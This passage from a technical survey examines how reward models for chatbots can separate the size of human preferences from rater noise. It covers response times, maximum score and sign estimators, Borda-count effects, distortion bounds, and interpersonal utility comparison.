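Fang and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data, in which the same true means and standard deviations generated both the comparisons and the threshold labels. The method recovered both the means and the standard deviations. Even when they corrupted 40% of the threshold labels, it did better than a Gaussian model trained on comparisons alone.

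The tests on real data sets had no human threshold labels, so an existing reward model from Skywork or one of two AI judges from DeepSeek scored every answer, and the thresholds were set at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. The table shows the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter reward models on RewardBench, a standard test where guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Bradley–Terry | Gaussian, no thresholds | Skywork thresholds | DeepSeek-V4-Pro thresholds | DeepSeek-V4-Flash thresholds |
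|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

The thresholds helped in eleven of the twelve comparisons with Bradley–Terry, but the large gains were all on MultiPref. On that dataset, a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes instead of vote shares also reached 58.6%. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the differences from Bradley–Terry ranged from −0.7 to +1.3 points. Reward models with 8 billion parameters showed a similar pattern on RewardBench, with gains of 8 to 11 points on MultiPref and less than 2 on HelpSteer2.

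It is hard to say how much of this improvement comes from identifying the noise. The Skywork model alone scores 93.1% on RewardBench, and the two DeepSeek judges score 86.1% and 81.7%. A small reward model could improve just by learning from a better model, and none of the competing models received the extra labels.

The source of the labels also changes what v means. A human rater might pass an answer on one day and fail it on another. The Skywork model gives an answer the same score every time, and the DeepSeek judges ran at temperature 0, which removes nearly all the randomness from their output. For the threshold labels, v therefore measures how badly the small reward model predicts the judge's score.

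The raters' votes also affect v, because the thresholds tie r to the judge's scores and v has to be set so that those scores fit the votes. Suppose 62% of raters prefer A. The square root in the formula has to be about 6.5 if the judge's scores put A ahead by 2, but only about 1.6 if they put A ahead by 0.5. A large v could therefore mean that raters were careless, that they disagreed, or that the judge exaggerated the difference. In PersonalLLM, even the votes came from ten reward models, so v there cannot describe human noise.

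### Graded strength of preference

Many data sets record whether the chosen answer was slightly or much better. Suppose a rater calls A "much better" than B when the reward gap plus noise exceeds 2, and "slightly better" when it is between 0 and 2. The chance of calling A either slightly or much better is then σ(α × gap), and the chance of calling it much better is σ(α × [gap − 2]). These two probabilities determine both the gap and the scale α.

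| Gap | Scale | "A is better" | "A is much better" | "B is much better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 62% | 18% | 8% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 62% | 50% | 27% |

The split between A and B is the same in both rows, but noisy raters express strong preferences far more often, and in both directions. This difference is visible because the boundary at 2 is fixed, as the thresholds were for single answers. The models Zhang and colleagues trained on graded labels also relied on fixed boundaries.

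But a rater may say "much better" only when the difference is large compared with their own uncertainty. The boundary then moves with the scale, so the probability of "much better" becomes σ(α × gap − 2), and both rows of the table would show 18%. In an appendix on models of this kind, Khorasani and colleagues likewise warn that boundaries absorb any change in scale if they can vary freely between prompts.

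Their own method, uncertainty-normalised DPO, treats each grade as a margin m, and they prove a theorem about when known margins identify a prompt's scale. It concerns the score

u = α[r(A) − r(B) − m].

Knowing u and m for every comparison on a prompt is enough to determine the scale and all the reward gaps, unless each answer can be assigned a number h such that m = h(A) − h(B) in every comparison. In that case, shifting the rewards can compensate exactly for any change in scale.

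Take three answers, A, B and C, with a margin of 1 in each of the comparisons A–B, B–C and A–C. No suitable numbers h exist, because A would have to be 1 above B, B would have to be 1 above C, and yet A would have to be only 1 above C. Now add the scores for A–B and B–C and subtract the score for A–C. The reward gaps cancel, which leaves

u(A–B) + u(B–C) − u(A–C) = −α(1 + 1 − 1) = −α.

For example, if the margin is 1 and the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, subtracting the third score from the sum of the first two gives −0.5, so the scale is 0.5. Dividing each score by the scale and adding the margin gives reward gaps of 2, 2 and 4.

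If the margin between A and C were 2 instead, the same rewards and scale would produce scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The first two scores minus the third equal zero, so we can't determine the scale from them. A scale of 1 with gaps of 1.5, 1.5 and 3 gives the same scores.

If the margins were exactly proportional to the true reward gaps, they would always add up in this way, so the theorem's method would fail. The method works only when no single set of quality scores, one per answer, has differences that match all the margins. This happens, for example, when a rater calls A slightly better than B, B slightly better than C, and A only slightly better than C.

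Khorasani and colleagues state that the theorem does not justify how they estimate the scale. One reason is that nobody observes u. A data set contains votes and grades, and recovering u would require the probabilities behind them. Another is that the condition almost never holds in the data. Excluding records that compare an answer with itself, it holds for none of the 6,765 training prompts in HelpSteer2 and for 12 of the 22,756 in HelpSteer3. In 11 of those 12, the same two answers appear more than once with different grades.

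The margins are not really known either. The researchers set them to 1, 2 and 3, which assumes that the grades are evenly spaced. They found that when all but one of the raters of a pair in HelpSteer3 agreed on the winner, the remaining rater sided with them 96.35% of the time if their average grade was low, and 100% of the time if it was medium or high. This suggests that the grades carry information, but it doesn't show whether the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 1 to 2.

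The method's success in training better chatbots therefore has to stand on its own, without support from the theorem.

### Response times

People tend to choose quickly when one option is clearly better and slowly when the options are close. The economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer used this regularity in *Time Will Tell* (2021). Without assumptions about how the noise is distributed, choices alone do not show which option a person prefers, since an occasional large error in one direction could outweigh many small ones in the other. Response times can help settle this. If someone picks A quickly 60% of the time and B slowly the other 40%, the choices of B were probably near-ties, and the person prefers A.

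Studies of reward learning usually assume a more specific account, the drift-diffusion model from psychology. While a person considers two answers, evidence builds up from zero. It drifts towards A at a rate equal to the reward gap, with random fluctuations on the way. The person picks A when the evidence reaches a boundary at +b, and picks B when it reaches −b. A wide boundary describes a cautious person, who takes longer and makes fewer mistakes. The model gives

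P(A over B) = σ(2b × gap)

mean time = (b/gap) × (share choosing A − share choosing B).

The choice rule is the ordinary logit with a scale of 2b. Dividing the difference in shares by the mean time gives gap/b. Choices therefore reveal the gap multiplied by the boundary, and adding times reveals the gap divided by it. Together they identify both:

gap² = ½ × log[P(A)/P(B)] × (share choosing A − share choosing B)/mean time.

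This solves part of the problem. In every row of the table, 62% of raters pick the better answer. Time is in arbitrary units.

| Situation | True gap | Drift | Boundary | Mean time | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Large difference, hasty raters | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Large difference, hard to see | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.25 |

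Response times distinguish hasty raters from raters who see little difference, but they do not show whether the difference is small or just hard to see. If an error in a proof is so well hidden that only a quarter of the true reward gap turns into drift, raters will be as slow and as divided as if the proofs were nearly equally good. The model's assumption that drift equals the reward gap fails on the technical prompts.

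When the assumption holds, response times make each vote far more informative. They still distinguish a large gap from an enormous one, which votes hardly do. The table shows how much information one vote provides about the gap when the boundary is 1, using formulas from *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025).

| True gap | Choice only | Choice and time |
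|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.25 |

At a gap of 4, one timed vote gives as much information as nearly 200 untimed ones. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, when rewards are a weighted sum of features, the variance of the estimated weights grows exponentially with the size of the true weights if the learner uses only choices, but only linearly if it also uses response times.

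Their method has to predict how long each comparison will take on average, and an error in that prediction would normally distort the rewards. They designed a loss in which small errors of this kind almost cancel:

loss = [y − (T − t̂)r̂ − r·t̂]².

Here y is +1 or −1 for the choice, T is the actual response time, t̂ is the predicted time, r̂ is a rough first estimate of the reward gap, and r is the estimate that training improves. The method was tested on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 comparisons of AI-generated images. It gave smaller errors than learning from choices alone, and the learner then chose better between images. But the choices and response times were simulated from the diffusion model of decision-making, with an existing reward model standing in for people's values.

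Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, describe a learner that has limited time to find the option a person likes best. For each question, it divides the average choice by the average response time, then fits the feature weights by ordinary linear regression. The researchers fitted the diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of real choices and response times, then simulated the learner 300 times for each case. The learner was consistently less likely to pick the wrong option when it used response times. Because the simulated people followed the diffusion model exactly, the experiment couldn't test whether real people do.

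Both methods estimate gap/b, which is harmless if everyone has the same boundary. If boundaries differ, learning from choices alone exaggerates the gaps of cautious people, while dividing by time shrinks them. The square-root formula above avoids both errors. Its results were less consistently good in the tests by Li and colleagues, but they simulated one person at a time, so the boundary never varied and the tests could not show the formula's main advantage.

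*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies reward models that adapt to a new type of person from a few example judgements. It fixes the boundaries at ±½, which makes the choice rule exactly the Bradley–Terry model. With choices alone, the reward models cannot adapt to every possible set of values, but they can if they also have response times from several people of the same type.

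Response times can also help when raters want different things. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by 4, so B is better by 0.5 on average. With a boundary of ½, A still gets 52% of the votes, because each vote counts the same however strongly the rater feels. Those who prefer B take about half as long to answer, which shows that they care more.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this to estimate the average reward gap. Each vote counts as +w for A or −w for B, where the weight w is large for fast votes and close to zero for very slow ones. They derive the only smooth weighting whose average equals the true average gap for any mix of preferences. The method works even if each rater is anonymous and votes only once.

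The weights depend on the boundary, which they estimate from the fastest responses. How soon these arrive depends mainly on how far the evidence has to travel, and much less on the drift. The estimate is the limit of

−log(average of e^(−sT))/√(2s)

as s grows, because a large s makes the average depend almost entirely on the shortest times. On simulated data and on real choices between smaller payments now and larger ones later, the method did as well as a version that knew the boundary. The choice-only method stopped improving at a fixed error however much data it had.

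The method depends on everyone having the same boundary, which Echenique and colleagues compare to assuming a common temperature. A rater who hurries has a narrow boundary, and the method will treat the resulting fast votes as signs of strong preference. It would therefore give hasty raters more influence, whereas an ordinary reward model gives them less.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, make a weaker assumption. They use only the order of the response times within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by the same rater. A rater who is twice as slow as everyone else on every comparison still has the same order. For a faster comparison with an estimated gap of g₁ in favour of the chosen answer and a slower one with a gap of g₂, the loss is

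−log[e^(g₁)/(e^(g₁) + e^(g₂) + 1)] − log[e^(g₂)/(e^(g₂) + 1)].

The 1 in each denominator stands for a gap of zero, so the loss is low when both chosen answers are ahead and the faster choice has the larger gap. A group with one comparison gives the usual Bradley–Terry loss. In simulations with response times that varied between groups, the method matched Bradley–Terry using 61% to 83% of the data. Shuffling the times removed the benefit, so the benefit came from the information in them. In the experiment with language models, however, the researchers measured strength by agreement between annotators instead of response time.

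Raters who compare chatbot answers also spend most of their time reading. Suppose 88% of raters pick the better answer after deciding for an average of 3 seconds. If the recorded time includes another 60 seconds of reading, the estimate of gap/b falls to 1/21 of its correct value, and pairs of long answers will look like near-ties. Li and colleagues found that ignoring the time people take to absorb the options made little difference, but they modeled that time as constant for each person. Sawarni and colleagues point out that this time may depend on the text.

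Comparing times only between pairs of similar length would remove some of the distortion. Starting the clock after raters finish reading would not fully solve the problem, because people begin to form a preference while they read. Crowdworkers also get distracted, and Li and colleagues suggest tracking eye movements to filter out unreliable times. Echenique and colleagues note that the standard preference data sets for language models do not record response times, though adding them would take little work.

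## Estimating values without modelling the noise

A developer can use only which answer won more than half the votes, without working out how noisy each choice was. If people share the same values, noise changes the size of the majority but not which answer wins.

### Counting correct predictions

Manski (1975), in *Maximum score estimation of the stochastic utility model of choice*, turned this into a method for estimating utility weights. The analyst tries a set of weights, predicts every choice as if there were no noise, and scores a point for each correct prediction. The best weights are the ones that maximise

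score(w) = average of y × sign(w·Δx),

where y is +1 if the person picked A and −1 if they picked B, and Δx is the difference between the features of A and those of B. In Tamer (2018), *The ET Interview*, Manski recalls arriving at this while "mucking around" to see whether criteria other than likelihood would work.

Suppose a rater picks A when the reward gap plus an error is positive. The method assumes that the median error is zero for every pair, so errors favour A as often as B. If the gap is positive, the rater then picks A more than half the time. The spread and shape of the errors can differ in any way between prompts or raters, and the method doesn't assume a logistic curve. The 1975 paper mentions the median condition only in passing. Manski (1985), in *Semiparametric analysis of discrete response*, proved that the estimates converge to the right weights.

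But the assumption rules out bias. If 60% of raters believe a fluent falsehood, the majority is wrong, and the prediction that earns the most points is wrong too.

Manski and Thompson (1985), in *Operational Characteristics of Maximum Score Estimation*, compared maximum score with an ordinary logit on simulated data. The logit's typical error was 1.1 to 5.2 times that of maximum score under one pattern of strongly uneven noise, and 1.5 to 9.4 times under another. In one case the logit gave the slope the wrong sign. But maximum score's typical error was 1.2 to 2 times the logit's when the noise was constant, and 1.7 to 3.8 times when it was mildly uneven. Manski and Thompson suggest using maximum score to check a logit, and discarding the logit if the two differ markedly.

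### What the method gives up

Doubling every weight changes no prediction, so maximum score cannot recover the size of the weights. If the reward is a weighted sum, maximum score still recovers the ratios of the weights, and tuning the penalty coefficient λ makes up for the missing multiplier. With a flexible reward model, maximum score also fails to recover the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards. For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for three answers earn the same score as rewards of 0, 1 and 100, but training on the two sets with a penalty would produce very different chatbots.

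The estimates also converge slowly, with an error that usually shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/3), where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many comparisons, while a correctly specified logit needs four times as many. Horowitz (1992) notes in *A Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator for the Binary Response Model* that the theory behind this rate gives no usable margins of error. He replaces the sudden jump in the score with a smooth step.

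Convergence is slow because most of the information comes from near-ties. Almost any sensible weights predict the winner of a lopsided comparison. If the data contain no near-ties, a range of weights can achieve the top score. *Sharp and Robust Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov, 2023) shows that the same can happen when features take only a few values, such as yes or no.

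Finding the best weights is also hard, because a small change in them usually flips no predictions. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which way to move. Manski and Thompson's program searched along circles of weights. It could find the best point on any one circle by calculating exactly where each prediction flips, but it had to try many circles. With 10,000 observations and 11 features, one round took 54 seconds on a 1985 computer. A reward model has far too many parameters for this kind of search.

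### Asking for the trade-off directly

Maximum score cannot recover the true weights in the earlier data, which were 2 for accuracy and 1 for warmth. No comparison made people choose between the two qualities, so any two positive weights predict every majority correctly. The ordinary logit wrongly gave warmth the larger weight. Maximum score leaves the ratio undetermined, so the developer can at least see that the data are not enough to estimate it.

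A pair of answers that sets one quality against the other can show which quality has the larger weight. In the example about the two medicines, one answer was a unit more accurate and the other a unit warmer, so the accurate answer was better by 1. It wins 56% of the votes at a scale of 0.25, 73% at a scale of 1 and 98% at a scale of 4. Any of these majorities shows that accuracy has the larger weight.

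The developer can find out how much larger by varying the amount of warmth. One unit of accuracy wins against 1.5 units of warmth but loses against 2.5, so accuracy's weight is between 1.5 and 2.5 times warmth's. Further pairs would narrow the range. The noise affects only how many votes this takes. At a scale of 1, accuracy wins the first of these comparisons with 62% of the votes, and about 70 votes would put that majority two standard errors above half. At a scale of 0.25, it wins with 53%, and the developer needs about 1,000 votes to reach the same threshold.

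An ordinary logit can also use direct trade-offs, but its estimates depend on how many there are. Suppose comparisons like the one about medicines have a scale of 1 and make up a tenth of the data, with the rest split evenly between the two original kinds. The fitted weights are then 0.73 on accuracy and 0.75 on warmth, so the warm answer still scores slightly higher. If these comparisons make up a third of the data, the weights are in the correct ratio, at 1 and 0.5. Maximum score gives accuracy the larger weight in both cases.

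This approach requires the developer to know which qualities matter and to write answers that trade them off. People may make different trade-offs in different settings, so the pairs should come from the setting where the chatbot will have to make the trade-off.

### The sign estimator

So far, everyone has shared the same values. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, apply the same idea to people whose values differ, with the aim of learning the average utility of each answer. They replace the Bradley–Terry loss with

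loss = −average of y × sign(r(A) − r(B)),

which is Manski's score with a minus sign.

The method assumes that people's values are symmetric around the average. For each person who prefers A to B by 2 more than average, another prefers it by 2 less. Let t be A's average utility minus B's, and let d be a person's deviation from that gap, so the person picks A with probability σ(t + d). If t is zero, two people with opposite deviations pick A with probabilities σ(d) and σ(−d), which sum to 1, so the vote splits evenly. Raising t raises everyone's probability of picking A. A therefore wins a majority exactly when its average utility is higher. A mixed logit with normally distributed weights satisfies this assumption.

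As printed, the general assumption requires symmetry only for each answer separately, which is not enough. Suppose three equally common types of people deviate from the average by −1, 0 and 1 in how they value A, and by 0, 1 and −1 in how they value B. Both lists are symmetric. But if A is better by 0.1 on average, A's value minus B's is −0.9, −0.9 and 2.1 for the three types, and A gets only 49% of the votes. For rewards that are weighted sums, Aouad and colleagues assume that all the weights are jointly symmetric, which rules this out.

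Their model gives everyone the same scale, but the argument also works when scales differ, as long as a person's scale is unrelated to their values. It can fail if careful raters want something different from hurried ones. Suppose half the raters are careful, with a scale of 1, and prefer the short answer by 1, while the other half are hurried, with a scale of 0.25, and prefer the long answer by 1.5. The long answer has the higher average value, but the short one gets 57% of the votes.

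Aouad and colleagues prove that the angle between the estimated weights and the true average weights shrinks at roughly the same 1/n^(1/3) rate. Minimising the loss exactly is computationally intractable in general, so they use a smooth step and make it steeper during training. Using a convex substitute such as the logistic loss, which is the usual shortcut, would give the standard fit again.

They tested the method on 200 "digital twins", simulated people based on real interviews of about 500 questions each. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted utility weights to these probabilities, treated the weights as the truth, and simulated votes from them. The table compares the results with the average weights. Disagreement is the share of pairs on which the reward model and the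 average utility rank the two answers differently.

| Variance between twins | Angle, standard fit | Angle, sign estimator | Disagreement, standard fit | Disagreement, sign estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 63.2° | 41.6° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Twelve times larger | 74.4° | 49.7° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorted people into two, three or five groups and fitted a reward model to each, even though that method used information about which votes came from the same person. The twins' values did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the sign estimator evidently works despite some asymmetry. But every simulated voter had the same logistic noise, so the experiment did not test whether the estimator works when the noise varies.

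### How the standard fit weighs people

Aouad and colleagues also work out whose values the standard fit represents. When the fit is as good as possible, the predicted votes match the real ones on average, weighted by each feature:

E[σ(ŵ·Δx)Δx] = E[σ(w_k·Δx)Δx].

Here ŵ is the fitted list of weights and w_k is person k's own list, including their scale. The right-hand side averages over people as well as pairs. If Δx follows a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance S, a result called Stein's lemma gives

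E[σ(w·Δx)Δx] = E[σ′(w·Δx)] × Sw,

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve. Applying this to both sides and cancelling S leaves

ŵ ∝ average of c_k·w_k, where c_k = E[p_k(1 − p_k)].

The slope equals p(1 − p), and p_k is the probability that person k picks A, so the multiplier c_k is the average variance of that person's votes. The variance is 0.25 for a comparison on which they are undecided and about 0.02 for one on which they pick the same answer 98% of the time.

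The table shows the effect for people with weaker and stronger preferences. Strength is the standard deviation of a person's standardised gaps across pairs, and the pull is the strength times the multiplier.

| Strength of preferences | Multiplier c | Pull on the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

A person whose preferences are sixteen times as strong has less than twice the pull. As preferences become extremely strong, the pull levels off at about 0.4, because the multiplier shrinks only in inverse proportion to their strength. Aouad and colleagues mistakenly state that the pull falls to zero.

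Whether this discounting is a fault depends on why a person is certain. Someone who uses a screen reader may always reject answers laid out as diagrams because they can't use them. If the goal is to maximise average benefit, that strong preference should count in full. But another person may be just as certain only because they read carefully, with no more at stake than anyone else. Discounting then helps stop careful raters from counting for more than hurried ones. Since w_k already includes the scale, the votes alone do not show which kind of person cast them.

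### Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) describe the standard fit as a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks alternatives by average win rate. When people differ, the ranking can change with the mix of alternatives that raters saw.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally common types of people.

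| Answer | Reward for type 1 | Reward for type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If C makes up 2% of the sampled answers and A and B share the rest equally, the standard fit correctly ranks B first, but if C makes up 4%, it wrongly ranks A first. B wins a narrow majority against each of the others, so majority choice correctly picks B in this example whatever the mix of sampled answers.

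The amount of noise can matter even when it is the same for everyone. In the example, if all three answers are equally common, the standard fit ranks A above B at a temperature of 1 but B above A at a temperature of 2. Changing the temperature would only rescale the rewards if everyone had the same values, but when values differ, it changes how much a strong preference counts relative to a weak one.

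Shirali and colleagues estimated how often the mix of alternatives matters in practice, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys. Changing the mix could alter the Borda ranking of the response options for 306 questions, and the top option for 136 of them.

### When a mild majority outvotes an intense minority

Aouad and colleagues give an example where the standard fit fails. In it, 70% of people prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by 10. B is better by 2.3 on average, but A gets 51% of the votes, so the standard fit scores A higher.

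The sign estimator makes the same mistake, because it also follows the majority. The example violates its symmetry assumption, since the 30% who like A much less than average are not balanced by anyone who likes it much more. Average utility and majority choice are most likely to differ when a minority has intense preferences, which is also when symmetry is least plausible.

Shirali and colleagues give a less extreme example, about the length of summaries. One third of people value a short summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a long one at 0. Another third value long at 4, medium at 1 and short at 0. The rest value medium at 1 and the others at 0. Short and long summaries each have a higher average value than medium ones (1.33 against 1), but medium wins 50.3% of the votes against each of them.

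### Why no voting rule can always find the average

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the problem is not specific to any one method. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone has the same scale α, and that each person makes one comparison.

Suppose α is 5 and there are many possible answers. About 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 80% value the special answer at 0 and the rest at 0.1. The special answer's average utility is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. But every comparison splits almost evenly, and slightly adjusting the size of the minority makes the split exact. The votes then give no information about which answer is special, so no method can do better than guessing.

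Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(α/2) × (1 + e^(−α))/(1 − e^(−α)).

This is 1.08 when α = 1, 2.5 when α = 5, and 5 when α = 10. More consistent voters make the problem worse, because their votes reveal less about how strongly they care.

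Nash learning from human feedback, proposed by Munos and colleagues, achieves this bound. It looks for a mixture of answers that wins at least half the time against any other mixture the chatbot could give. The standard method's worst case is at least about α for large α when nothing limits how far the chatbot may drift from its reference model, and it can grow exponentially with α when there is such a limit. Exponential growth can occur when most comparisons involve an answer the chatbot is barely allowed to give, because accommodating those comparisons makes the fit less accurate on the answers the chatbot can actually choose between.

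### Learning from unanimous votes

Shirali and colleagues prove a similar impossibility for any smooth choice curve. If the data do not show who cast which vote, even the ranking of answers by average reward is not learnable. They then ask how much information about the raters would be enough. Two votes from the same person allow an approximate correction to DPO, because they help to reveal how much people's reward gaps vary. (Response times, which Echenique and colleagues use, are another way out.)

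An exact solution exists if a member of every type votes on every pair. Suppose there are K equally common types, and type k has a reward gap of g_k. For one voter, the odds of picking A are e^(g_k). The odds that all K voters pick A, compared with all of them picking B, are the product of these:

e^(g_1) × … × e^(g_K) = e^(K × average gap).

Unanimous votes therefore reveal the average gap. In the summary example, the three types' value gaps between the medium and short summaries are −3, 1 and 1. All three types agree in only 9% of votes, but 73% of these are for the short summary, which is better on average even though it loses the ordinary majority vote.

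However, the method discards every vote with any disagreement. With ten types who are all nearly indifferent, only about one vote in 500 is unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, this waste is unavoidable for any method that trains the chatbot directly, using a loss that is summed over comparisons and depends on the answers only through the chatbot's probabilities for them. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the rewards would use all the data, but it takes more computation and storage.

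The researchers tested the unanimous-vote method on Anthropic's HH data, with simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium-length conversations. Reward models agreed with the average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for the standard fit. For DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, the researchers redrew the three votes on each pair until all three agreed, so the new method had a label for every pair and the comparison did not account for the discarded votes.

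The calculation also depends on the noise. If type k has scale α_k, the exponent becomes the sum of α_k·g_k, so the most consistent types get the most weight. Recovering a true average from unanimous votes would therefore still require knowing everyone's scale.

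## What each treatment implies for the values a system acts on

If 56% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, a reward model with a scale of 1 gives A a reward 0.25 higher than B's. A model that sets the scale of that comparison to 0.25 gives A a reward 1 higher. Both models predict the same votes, but chatbots trained on their rewards differ, and which chatbot is better depends on why the vote was close.

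### Three readings of a close vote

The raters may have made errors because the flaw in B is hard to find, even though A is clearly better. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) describes a model by Paulo Natenzon in which a person learns about the options from imperfect signals, which are noisier when the comparison is hard. On this reading, the system should pursue the reward r, because a low scale reflects the raters' difficulty and not what they want. If votes converge on A when raters get more time or when somebody points out the flaw, that would support this reading.

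It would also help if people showed the same preference in a different task, such as putting a value on each answer. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) tests whether one stable preference lies behind both choices and valuations. If it does, and the noise is identical in both tasks, a person must favour A equally often in each. If the noise differs, the two rates can be far apart, even when the errors average zero. For example, an error that is +1 nine times in ten and −9 the tenth time averages zero but is positive 90% of the time. A mismatch between choices and valuations therefore doesn't prove that people have no clear preference.

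Choices may also be noisy because raters are nearly indifferent. They understand both answers but hardly mind which one they get. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) interprets the difference in utility as the intensity of a preference, so errors become rarer as intensity grows. The same difference also represents how easy the comparison is. If intensity and ease always go together, the standardised gap αr measures how much people care, and the system should pursue it. They don't go together when a flaw is serious but well hidden.

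To test whether raters are nearly indifferent, a developer could improve A by an amount that they value at 1 on any prompt. Support for A should then rise from 56% to 78% if the original gap was 0.25 with a scale of 1, but only to 62% if the gap was 1 with a scale of 0.25. As with any planted feature, the improvement has to be as hard to judge as the rest of the answer.

Finally, the vote may combine different preferences. One person may want a short answer on a phone and a long one at a desk, or some people may always want short answers and others long ones. In either case, neither r nor αr for the pooled vote describes what anyone wants. If the system can observe the context or the person, it should use a separate reward for each. Otherwise, the natural target is the average of the separate reward gaps, which cannot be worked out from the pooled vote alone. Repeating a question can show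 whether the same people give the same answer each time. Rewording it, as Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest, can show whether one person's answer depends on what the wording brings to mind.

### An intense minority or a consistent one

Suppose 60% of a population choose X over Y with probability 0.60, while the other 40% choose Y with probability 0.95. The standardised gap is log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 in favour of X for the larger group, and log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 in favour of Y for the smaller one. The table shows two ways to turn these gaps into rewards, with positive numbers favouring X.

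| Assumption | Gap for the 60% | Gap for the 40% | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise, unequal intensity | 0.41 | −2.94 | −0.93 |
| Equal intensity, unequal noise | 1 | −1 | +0.2 |

With equal noise, Y is better on average because the minority cares about seven times as much. With equal intensity, X is better because more people prefer it. (The unit in the bottom row is arbitrary, so only the sign of the 0.2 matters.)

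X gets 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 38% of the votes, so a pooled Bradley–Terry fit scores X below Y by 0.49. The ranking is the same as in the equal-noise row, but the gap is only about half as large because, as Aouad and colleagues showed, pooling gives less weight to people who are nearly certain.

X has the higher average reward unless the minority cares more than 1.5 times as much as the majority. The standardised gaps differ by a factor of 7.3, so X is better if the minority's scale is at least 4.8 times the majority's. Gölz and colleagues rule out any difference in scale by giving everyone the same temperature, so in their model anyone who chooses more consistently must care more.

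More choice data cannot show whether one person has stronger preferences than another or chooses less noisily. Noise in a random utility model is measured in the same unit as reward, so anyone who assumes that two people are equally noisy is already comparing their rewards. Response times do not solve this problem, because using them requires a similar assumption about what is the same for everyone.

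### Comparing how much people care

Harsanyi's *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) gives the example of somebody deciding which friend should have a spare ticket to a Mozart concert by asking who would enjoy it most. Lionel Robbins and many later economists doubted that such comparisons mean anything, since nobody can look into another person's mind. Harsanyi replies that the same psychological laws connect everyone's circumstances to their satisfaction, and that tastes differ because of genes, education and experience. We know these laws poorly, so our comparisons will often be wrong, but they still mean something. Harsanyi concedes that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging how much other people enjoy an obscure kind of abstract art.

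Maximising average reward requires comparing one person's gains and losses in utility with another's, but not their levels of utility. The arbitrary zero point of each person's reward therefore doesn't affect which outcome has the highest average, but the unit can. A developer who wanted to help whoever is worst off, in the spirit of John Rawls, would need to compare levels instead.

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem is the usual justification for adding up utilities. It assumes that individuals and society both rank gambles by expected utility, and that society is indifferent whenever every individual is. Society must then maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites the theorem to support using a weighted sum, and takes the weights as an input. Aouad and colleagues also cite it, but note that their utilities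 concern definite outcomes, not gambles. The theorem therefore gives no reason to treat how consistently someone chooses between two answers as a measure of how strongly they prefer one.

It doesn't determine the weights either. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, illustrate this with two equally large groups whose members choose without noise. In the first group, 90% prefer option a by 1 unit of utility and the rest prefer b by 1. In the second, 70% prefer b by 1 and the rest prefer a by 1. Option a has the higher average utility. If everyone in the second group cares three times as much, b has the higher average, although nobody's choices have changed.

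In 1881, Francis Edgeworth proposed using the smallest improvement a person can notice as a common unit. *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) derives the same unit from an axiom that society should prefer a change affecting only one person exactly when that person noticeably prefers it. A difference the person can't notice therefore doesn't matter to society, and one noticeable step counts equally for everyone.

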